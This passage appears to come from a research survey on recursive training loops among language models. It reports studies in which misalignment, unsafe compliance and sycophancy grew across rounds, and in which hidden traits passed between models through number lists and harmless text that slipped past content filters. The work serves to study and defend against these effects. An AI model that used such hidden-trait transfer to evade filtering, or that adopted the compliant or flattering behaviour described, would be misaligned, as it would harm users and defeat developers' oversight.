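The way a model generates text could also affect whether a trait fades. Suppose a program samples only from the most probable words that together make up 80% of the probability. If a word that expresses the trait has a probability of 3% and falls outside this group, it never appears in the training data, and the next model learns to avoid it. If its probability is 40%, its chance of being sampled rises to 50%. A loop with these settings would tend to remove weak traits and strengthen dominant ones.

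### Continuing from the last model or starting again

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers. It makes the chosen answer more probable, and the rejected one less probable, than they were under the model at the start of the round. Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This imitates a company whose users always prefer its newest model.

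When each round continued from the latest model, traits grew under a wide range of settings. The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and between 40 and 160 pairs of answers per round. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, and misalignment only slightly. Superstitious optimism grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round, and some runs ended with an extreme form of the trait. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds earlier instead of the original model.

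The traits mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception used a large dataset and a learning rate that stayed constant instead of falling during training, but its score stopped rising after the second round.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters so much. Let p be the probability that a model shows the trait, and let d be the difference between the latest and the original model in log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Chosen and rejected answers differ in the trait only because d is above zero, so suppose that a round of training pushes the model by a × d, where a is the strength of the training. A model that continues from the previous round adds this push to the d it already has:

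d′ = d + ad = (1 + a)d.

A model that restarts begins at zero and receives only the new push:

d′ = ad.

Continuing therefore makes the trait grow at any strength above zero, while restarting makes it grow only if a is greater than 1. In the table, the original model shows the trait 5% of the time, and the seed model shows it 8% of the time.

| Round | Continuing, a = 0.3 | Restarting, a = 0.3 | Restarting, a = 1.2 |
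|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed model) | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 25.3% | 5.0% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 5.0% | 54.1% |

Roe and colleagues saw a similarly slow start, with the models' early scores close to the original model's. The calculation may also explain why only unusually heavy training produced growth after a restart, but not why that growth soon stopped.

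The reliable growth came from combining a preference with parameters that carried over between rounds; carrying over the parameters was not enough by itself. Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they trained one model on its own documents without restarting or using preferences. In supervised fine-tuning, hopelessness grew again in 16 of 30 repetitions when each round continued from the last, and in 20 of 30 when it restarted.

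Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. Restarting from the original model also discards any improvements stored only in the parameters, and it can protect only against traits that the original model lacks. If the original model flatters users as often as the latest one does, then d is zero, so this form of preference training neither strengthens nor weakens the flattery, and a restarted model flatters users just as often.

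The situation changes if real users choose the answers, because they may prefer flattery even when both models offer it. Roe and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could plausibly grow in deployed models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models could learn users' beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn them again from new data. Users' choices would then depend partly on the models' earlier output.

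### Growth at the cost of coherence

In the experiments with supervised fine-tuning and documents, amplified traits usually ruined the text. A model with growing superstitious optimism ended up writing little except strings of emojis. Models with amplified misalignment wrote short, repetitive insults, and those with amplified hopelessness apologized repeatedly. Roe and colleagues describe this trade-off as a natural shield, because a model this strange is no longer useful.

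This protection was incomplete. Some models that became more sycophantic through supervised fine-tuning still wrote fluently, praising people in formulaic but readable sentences for plans such as stopping their medication. Continued preference training also left coherence scores relatively high in most runs, although average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth round in the example Roe and colleagues examined most closely. As the optimism trait grew, the range of plausible next words at first widened, so the models were not just repeating one response. The range narrowed sharply only in the three runs that lost most of their coherence.

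An ensemble might weaken the shield further. An aggregator that selected answers for fluency would discard the emoji strings but could keep fluent answers that express the same trait. Over several rounds, this might produce a strong trait in readable form, or it might remove the trait if the most fluent answers expressed it least. Nobody has tested which effect would dominate.

### Biases that were there from the start

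Studies of social and political bias have more often found that the bias grows. In *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continued political news texts and trained on the results. Its output leaned further right over the rounds, even when the researchers used methods that limited model collapse. They also found that the neurons associated with the bias were largely different from those associated with the collapse. So keeping the text varied and accurate may not be enough to stop a bias from growing.

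In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compared restarting with continuing for a bias the model already had. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on human-written biographies and then on biographies it had generated. The model generated these either by completing the openings of real biographies or by writing new ones after seeing three examples. The table shows the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's occupations, where lower is better.

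| Round | Completions, continuing | Completions, restarting | New texts, continuing | New texts, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

The gap widened despite restarting, which fits the idea that a restart removes only what the starting model lacks. The model already had a gap of 10.3 before any training on biographies, and training on human biographies widened it before the loop began. The traits that Roe and colleagues planted came from a few examples and had little support in the original model. Under the theory of Ren and colleagues, a bias in the shared prior should grow, while a trait without that support should fade.

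The final gap for new texts under continued training may be smaller because the model became worse at the task, rather than because it became fairer. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and it recognised fewer occupations correctly. The gaps also move up and down between rounds, so small differences between the columns mean little.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before the usual signs of collapse appear. After one round of completions, the gap had widened by about two to four points while the knowledge score had hardly changed, which supports this conclusion. They also cite improving perplexity, but this is weaker evidence because they measured it on each round's own training text. Generated text becomes easier to predict as it becomes more uniform, regardless of the model's quality.

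### Misalignment that nobody planted

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the result that contrasts most with the work of Roe and colleagues. It studied self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra piece of text, and the student learns to respond as the teacher does, but without seeing that text itself. After each update, the student becomes the next teacher.

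Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful requests that the original models answered safely or refused, along with harmless extra text such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They then measured how often the trained models complied with 440 other unsafe requests. When the teacher wrote the training answers after seeing "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4-14B. It rose less when the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied only its probabilities.

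At first, the added text had left the models' compliance unchanged or reduced it, so testing the teacher before training would have given no warning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the text slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repeated training magnifies the shift. Safety training mostly affects those first words, so a small change there could undo much of its effect. They say this hypothesis needs further work.

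The control experiments suggest that repetition caused the rise in compliance. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original safe answers slightly reduced compliance, and distillation from a frozen copy of the original teacher did not increase it. An instruction not to help with the request produced no comparable rise. The effect therefore required both an updating teacher and extra text that pushed the loop in a harmful direction, much as preference training required both carried-over parameters and a preference.

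More realistic feedback had a similar but milder effect. When another model played a friendly user who welcomed refusals and asked for clear explanations, compliance still rose to as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless training questions did not cause the problem, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found harmless questions that did by calculating which ones would push the model towards compliance. The effect grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, up to the largest model tested, which had 32 billion parameters.

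Continued training eventually made the models produce broken text, but too late to prevent them from becoming highly compliant while keeping their scores in mathematics and instruction-following. For each model, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the version with the highest compliance among those with at most 5% broken answers. Their figures therefore show how unsafe a model can become during training, and a model stopped at an arbitrary point might look safer.

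Debate in an ensemble partly resembles this procedure, because training teaches each member to give the joint answer without seeing the other members' answers that led to it. Those answers could act as extra text that changes what every member learns. They might improve the members' answers, as they seem to do in mathematics, or cause side effects on questions outside the loop. Since each member continues from its own parameters, any such effect could build up from round to round. Checking for it would require safety tests on questions outside the loop every few rounds.

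## Traits that spread through reused model output

A trait that starts in one model or model version can spread to others when developers train them on its output. If the trait shows in the text, developers can search for it and filter it out. But a student model can also pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it, in which case filtering may not help. This hidden transfer is usually strongest when teacher and student share a base model, as the members of many ensembles do. In the one experiment that pooled several teachers, a rule requiring the teachers to agree blocked traits that only one of them had but passed on a habit they all shared.

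### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what the company found over the following months:

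1. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT. To train one of these, a playful style called Nerdy, OpenAI used a reward signal that favoured answers in that style.
2. With GPT-5.4, the creatures became more frequent. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins.
3. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same problem with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.
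4. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions. Yet as mentions rose there during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without those instructions.
5. The fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habits too.

By these figures, a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

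OpenAI observed each of these facts but inferred the feedback loop that connects them. On this account, the reward made creature words more common in the model's training outputs, OpenAI reused some of those outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the examples strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 did mention the creatures more than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the same reward may have affected it directly. OpenAI did not report the number of reused examples or any results from a model trained without them, so their contribution is unknown.

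OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that encouraged these mentions and filtered out examples with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against such mentions to its coding tool, Codex.

This happened in a single line of models, with no group of models pooling their answers. It fits the finding of Roe and colleagues that traits grow most reliably when a preference keeps pushing the model in the same direction. The habit was unusually easy to deal with. People noticed it because it was odd, it did no harm while OpenAI looked for the cause, and a filter could find it by searching for a few words, which would not work for flattery.

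### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can spread from one model to another through training data that never mentions it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was a copy of the same base model and never saw the instruction about owls, but it often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and found that students could also inherit misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning.

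*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues originally found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. A student whose parameters could all change named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. Another was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and trains a small addition to it. The addition's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of parameters. At rank 1, the lowest possible, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

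### The gradient argument

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared base matters. According to the summary in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), a single, small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its topic, moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space.

A simplified version of the proof is short. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the shared base and θ₀ + Δ those of the teacher, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On some unrelated input, the teacher's output differs from the base's by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each parameter on each output. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

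Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the output.

Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0. The strength of its trait is w₂, and its answer to an unrelated question is w₁ + 0.5w₂. Training raises the teacher's w₂ to 1, which also moves its answer to 0.5. A student that starts from the same base model learns to answer 0.5 in small steps and ends with w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2, so it acquires a fifth of the teacher's trait. If the student also learned the teacher's answer to a second question, and that answer combined the parameters in a different ratio, only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would fit both answers, and the student would acquire the whole trait.

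A student with a different base might compute its unrelated answer as w₁ − 0.5w₂. Learning to answer 0.5 would then move its trait to −0.2, opposite in sign to the teacher's.

The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same random parameters as the teacher had and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

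On 78% of steps, the student's training pushed it towards recognising digits. The push was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. When Kitkana and Arora removed this push from each step, the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits. A penalty that kept the student close to its starting behaviour early in training only delayed the transfer, and accuracy still reached 49%.

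### What the student learns

The gradient argument applies only if training has changed the teacher's parameters. A teacher that follows an instruction to love owls has the same parameters as the base model, so the argument doesn't explain the transfer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the instruction acts like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a network's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They calculated the vector as the average difference between the activity with and without the instruction.

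When researchers removed the vector for a preference from the teacher model as it generated numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the vector to a teacher with no instruction was enough for students to acquire it. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The vectors also helped predict which preferences would spread. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the base model did not create the preference, and students did not learn it from numbers either.

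Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this account. In their experiments with two other models, students of a teacher with an added vector imitated that vector, but students of an instructed teacher did not, even when they acquired the preference just as strongly. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements, since Hadley and Gultepe compared students with a vector derived from requests such as "Tell me about cats" instead of from the teacher's instruction. But this difference less easily explains why they also failed to train a steering vector directly on an instructed teacher's numbers.

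The researchers' own view is that the link between owls and particular numbers is an accident of the network's parameters. They tested this by adding random noise to the base model's parameters before making both teacher and student from it. If the link depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in the other. Both accounts imply that the same numbers would affect another network differently, because its accidental links would be different.

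The signal is also concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how probable each token was with and without the trait, and found that the five most revealing tokens in a text carried about 71% of the total difference for malicious responses and 67% for a love of owls. *Imprinting* (2026) compared answers from a teacher that accepted harm and one that avoided it. The teachers' choices diverged at about 2% of tokens, which were not mainly words about safety. For the harm-avoiding teacher, they were disproportionately function words, the small grammatical words that no content filter targets.

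### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their tests, the transfer of a trait from teacher to student depended heavily on the wording around the question. They trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". When questions about favourite animals came with the same instruction, 98% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Without it, 13% did, compared with 9% before training.

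They also found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when all parameters could change. When Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, however, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. Training all parameters could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more number lists.

Their explanation is that restrictions on training favour simple solutions, and adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to reproduce its numbers. Penalties for moving away from the base model had the same effect as a low rank. At rank 256 with 10,000 examples, a student acquired the preference strongly with a penalty but barely without one. A developer might add such a penalty to protect the members of a loop from one another's errors, but it could strengthen the transfer of hidden traits.

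### Teachers and students with different bases

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with different bases. Tang, Anand and Paulo did find some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small models whose starting parameters and pre-training text they knew. They trained thousands of students with varying settings and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no planted preference.

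| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The rise is in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. All these counts are well above chance, so a shared base is not necessary. But transfer was usually much weaker without it, and the strongest cases between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language.

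The transfer of a skill also depended on the base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher with an improved ability to count letters. A student with the same base model gained 16.8 percentage points from training on the teacher's text. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training on the task raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%.

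Preferences pass between different models more easily with on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text. Tang and colleagues transmitted a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher was stronger than one made from the student's own base model. They had removed bears from the text, but the teacher's scores still included probabilities for animal names. When they excluded those names from the training loss, almost none of the preference passed from one Pythia model to a larger one, but some still passed between copies of the same model.

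### Misalignment through harmless text

Misalignment spreads in the same way as animal preferences. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers by fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. They then used these teachers to train students with the same base model on harmless prompts. The table shows how often the Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but misaligned answers. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

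| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With on-policy distillation, the student never trained on text the teacher had written. Askin and colleagues suspected that the student occasionally wrote something misaligned and the teacher reinforced it. To test this, they had another model remove misaligned answers before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of the student's text. After three passes through the prompts, students trained with the filter were as misaligned as those trained without it.

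Accurate text didn't prevent the transfer either. When students matched a teacher's probabilities on the correct solutions that came with the mathematics problems, 21.8% of their answers were misaligned, still three times the original rate. In another experiment, one misaligned model wrote the text and a different one supplied the probabilities, and the student's misalignment followed that of the second model.

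In industrial pipelines where specialist teachers score a student's own answers, one specialist's misaligned trait could spread to the student, and checking the student's training text would not necessarily reveal it. The same methods can also reduce misalignment. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three methods brought misalignment close to the original model's level.

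### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Most defences require developers to name the trait they want to remove. Egan and colleagues avoid this by looking for whatever a teacher passes on consistently across unrelated tasks:

1. The teacher generates several datasets on different tasks.
2. Separate copies of the base model each train on one dataset, and the developers record how the parameters change.
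3. They calculate the average change, and how much the changes vary between datasets.
4. They give more weight to directions in which the changes vary little. In matrix form, the result is S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures the variation.

Suppose three datasets change a model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait and by 2, 5 and 5 in the direction of some skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the skill dominates. The variances are 0.0067 and 2, and dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 2 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

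Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and tried it on the tenth. Subtracting the right amount of it removed the preference and left performance on the task intact. Subtracting five to eight times the full amount made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, and a developer could use this to identify the hidden trait.

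The method returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so someone has to interpret it. It also assumes that the trait affects every dataset in much the same way, which was likely here because the teacher had the same instruction throughout. Finally, it can detect only differences from the base model, so if the base already has the teacher's trait, training on the teacher's output produces no change for the method to find.

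### What this means for an ensemble

The two-parameter example suggests what might happen if an ensemble pooled such outputs. Suppose three members share a base, the aggregator averages their unrelated answers, and each member trains until it gives that average.

| Members with the trait at first | Trait in those members afterwards | Trait in the other members afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.87 | 0.07 |
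| Two of three | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| All three | 1 | – |

The trait spreads but its average strength stays the same, as it does with averaging in the toy loop. When all three members have it, their unrelated answers already agree, so training changes nothing. Replacing one of these three with a clean copy of the base would not keep the trait out, because the other two would still have it. The copy would reach 0.13 after learning the pooled answer to one question, and would go higher with more questions. Similarly, the planted traits that Roe and colleagues tracked often survived for many rounds through text alone.

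Other aggregators could spread a trait less evenly. A router that sent most questions to one member would make that member the main teacher, and the others would pick up its hidden traits by training on its answers. A majority vote on final answers would offer little protection if members then trained on the winning member's full reasoning.

Only one published experiment appears to have tested subliminal learning with several teachers. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B on different data. Both learned to end their answers with a joke, but one also acquired a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles. A decoder that combined the two models then wrote training text for a fresh copy of the base model.

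The decoder changed a token's probability from the base model's value only if both teachers had moved it in the same direction, and then it used the smaller of the two changes. Suppose the base model gives "panda" a probability of 5%, one teacher gives it 60% and the other gives it 5%. Averaging the teachers would give 32.5%, but this rule gives 5%. If both teachers give 60%, the rule also gives about 60%.

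The student ended 86% of its answers with the joke, while its preference for the two animals exceeded the base model's by only 0.55 percentage points in total. The researchers wanted the student to learn the joke, but the rule kept it only because both teachers had it. As Narang and colleagues acknowledge, "agreement measures support, not correctness", so the rule would also have kept an unwanted trait that both teachers shared.

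In a test with four teachers, an unwanted trait got through more often as more of them shared it. When the decoder required support from any three teachers, it gave bad medical advice in 1 of 80 answers if one teacher had learned to give such advice, in 13 if two had, and in 36 if three had. Requiring all four to agree kept the rate in the trained student at 5% or less, even with three bad teachers, because the fourth could still block the advice.

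All of this took place in one round, with teachers that shared a base model. Nobody appears to have repeated it with teachers built on different base models, or over several rounds in which each member trains on the pooled text and then helps write more of it.

An ensemble with different base models should be better protected against signals hidden in numbers, but ordinary text can carry a trait from one model family to another. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher with a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. The researchers filtered out every answer that a model judged to hint at the preference, but students from other model families still picked it up. Later studies found that the filtered text still contained faint traces of the preference, which people and models could often recognise. Mixing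 base models also does not remove a trait that every member already has from similar pre-training, and models from different families share many of their mistakes.

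## What an outside anchor has to supply

An outside anchor can remove an error that all members share only if it supplies the right answers to the questions they get wrong, often enough to outweigh their agreement. For three members that train on their majority vote, the anchor must supply more than one training target in nine. Many real anchors only choose among the members' answers, so they can't correct an error that every member always makes. The loop also picks up the anchor's own errors, which is hardest to notice on questions of value.

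### How much truth breaks a consensus

Suppose that developers of the toy loop replace a share a of the targets for a question with the true answer, and the majority vote of three members provides the rest. If each member gives the false answer with probability p, the probability in the next round is

p′ = (1 − a)(3p² − 2p³).

The state p = 0, in which nobody gives the false answer, is always a fixed point. Any other fixed point must satisfy (1 − a)(3p − 2p²) = 1. The largest value of 3p − 2p² is 9/8, at p = 3/4, so this equation has no solution when 1 − a is below 8/9. The wrong consensus therefore disappears if a exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. With a smaller share, it can survive but is less than unanimous. At a = 5%, groups that start above p = 0.56 settle at 0.94, and groups that start below 0.56 settle at 0.

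The table follows groups that are unanimously wrong at the start.

| Round | Vote, 5% truth | Vote, 12% truth | Vote, 20% truth | Averaging, 5% truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.823 | 0.644 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.940 | 0.750 | 0.003 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.940 | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.358 |
| 30 | 0.940 | 0.083 | 0.000 | 0.215 |

A share of 12% is enough to remove the error, but it takes about 30 rounds. The single-multi evolution loop's experiments ran for only three. At that point the error would still be at 82%, and a developer might conclude that the anchor had failed.

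Larger groups require a higher share of true targets. The threshold is about 17% with five members and approaches 50% for very large groups. If 20% of the targets are true, each member gives the false answer 80% of the time. A vote among a hundred such members is almost certain to come out false, so the next targets are again 80% false.

By the same arithmetic, an anchor that is always wrong about a question overturns a correct consensus once it supplies more than a ninth of the targets. An anchor that is only sometimes wrong does less harm under voting. If human labels for a question are wrong 30% of the time, they must supply 17% of the targets to break a wrong consensus among three members. If they supply 20%, the group's error rate settles at about 7%, well below the labels' 30%, because voting suppresses errors that are in the minority.

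With averaging, any positive share of anchor labels eventually works, although at 5% it takes about 14 rounds to halve the error. The members end up with the anchor's own error rate, so if its labels are wrong 30% of the time, the members will be too.

However, *a* is the share of true targets on the question where the error occurs. If a fifth of all targets are true but the true ones all concern arithmetic, *a* is zero for a misconception about history. Learning from one question can correct the answers to another, as some of the majority-vote experiments showed, but a developer can't rely on this.

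### Supplying answers and choosing among them

The formula assumes an anchor that hands over the right answer. The anchors that developers actually use differ in whether they can do so.

| Anchor | What it adds | Can it bring in an answer that no member gives? | Whose errors come with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | Answers that people wrote | Yes | The writers' |
| A program that corrects outputs | Built-in rules, such as the laws of physics | Yes, within its rules | The programmers' |
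| A verifier that filters outputs | Acceptance or rejection | No | The verifier's |
| Running code | The result of a calculation | Only if the result itself becomes a target | Those of whoever turned the problem into code |
| People's choices among outputs | A ranking | No | The choosers' |
| A frozen model | The model's earlier answers | Only answers the members have since dropped | The frozen model's |

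### Human data, old and new

Developers can reuse one set of human data every round or collect new data as they go. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) points out that a loop built on one fixed set can never contain more information than that set. The set's random sampling errors stay in every later round.

New data do better, and reused model output then becomes useful because it carries a memory of earlier samples. Suppose each round estimates a number by giving weight w to a new human sample and 1 − w to an equally large sample from the previous model. If v is the sampling variance of one such sample, the variance V of the estimate settles where

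V = w²v + (1 − w)²(V + v).

Suppose each round's estimate gives weight w to a new sample of human data and weight 1 − w to a synthetic sample of the same size from the previous round's model. If v is the variance of an estimate from one new human sample, the long-run variance V is v when only the new sample is used (w = 1) and 0.667v when the weights are equal. It is lowest, at 0.618v, when w = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. He, Xu and Cheng found this optimum in several kinds of statistical model. It assumes that human data are right on average, in which case a shared starting bias would shrink to 38% of its size each round. If the people who write the data share the mistake, the loop settles on that mistake and the weighting only reduces the variation around it.

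Supposedly human data may also contain model output, which would reintroduce the ensemble members' errors. Xie and Hu describe proposals to watermark generated text so that developers can identify and filter it out.

How human data are distributed across categories can matter more than how much there is. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, trained an image generator for 20 rounds on a mixture of real photographs and its own pictures. A simulated user, who at first wanted only aeroplanes, chose which generated pictures to keep. The researchers aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% of the output each. When half of the training images were real photographs spread evenly over ten categories, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. When only a third were real but the researchers had chosen them to protect these four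 categories, the shares were 8.4% to 11.3%.

The researchers ran each mixture only once, and they knew beforehand which categories were at risk. Developers facing a shared misconception would first have to find it.

### How good a verifier has to be

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so many developers let a model write training data and then discard what a verifier rejects. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how reliable the verifier must be in a task with two possible labels. A model gives wrong labels to a share p of examples. The verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct labels are in the majority among those it keeps if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

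p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. They proved that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the remaining labels becomes perfectly accurate if p is below this point and perfectly inaccurate if p is above it.

The verifier does not need to be close to perfect. If it keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, the breakdown point is 75%, so the classifier learns the truth even when 70% of the original labels are wrong. But a verifier with the same average rates may keep 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones on questions where it shares the misconception, and the breakdown point for those questions is then 25%.

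Repeated filtering also works only if members sometimes give the correct answer. If they learn to give each answer as often as it appears among those that pass the filter, every round multiplies the odds of the false answer by ψ/φ. With a ratio of 1/3, an error rate of 99% falls to 29% in five rounds. An error rate of 100% doesn't fall at all, because the verifier has no correct answers to keep.

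Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. When it produced a single answer, that answer was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it ranked as most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. The network often generated an accurate answer but did not rank it first. New networks trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original. Accuracy nearly doubled when a program with access to the correct solutions filtered the answers before training.

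A more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier. When researchers filtered Llama-2's news summaries by keeping those to which a stronger model, Llama-3, assigned the highest probability, the results were about as good as with random selection. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own summaries. The researchers suggest that it selected examples that were easy to learn, and that it gained from news articles it had not seen in its first training. These experiments all used a single round of filtering, so they can't show where a loop would end.

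### The loop moves to the verifier's opinion

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed the process over many rounds in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their theory, a model estimates a set of numbers θ, and the verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, which they call its knowledge centre. The verifier accepts a generated data point only if it lies within a certain distance of what θ_c predicts. If the model's predictions are higher than those of θ_c, the verifier rejects more of the model's high points than its low ones, so the average of the accepted points moves towards what θ_c predicts. They proved that the model converges to θ_c as the number of accepted examples per round grows.

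Without the verifier, a round does not change the expected estimate, just as averaging does not in the toy loop. Adding the verifier makes the verifier's own estimate a stable fixed point. A stricter verifier moves the model to that point faster but does not change where the point is.

This can produce early progress that later reverses. Suppose the true value is 0, the model starts at 1, the verifier's centre is −0.3, and each round moves the model a fifth of the way to that centre.

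| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Long run | −0.30 | 0.30 |

A developer who stopped after six rounds would have an almost perfect model and no sign that the verifier was biased.

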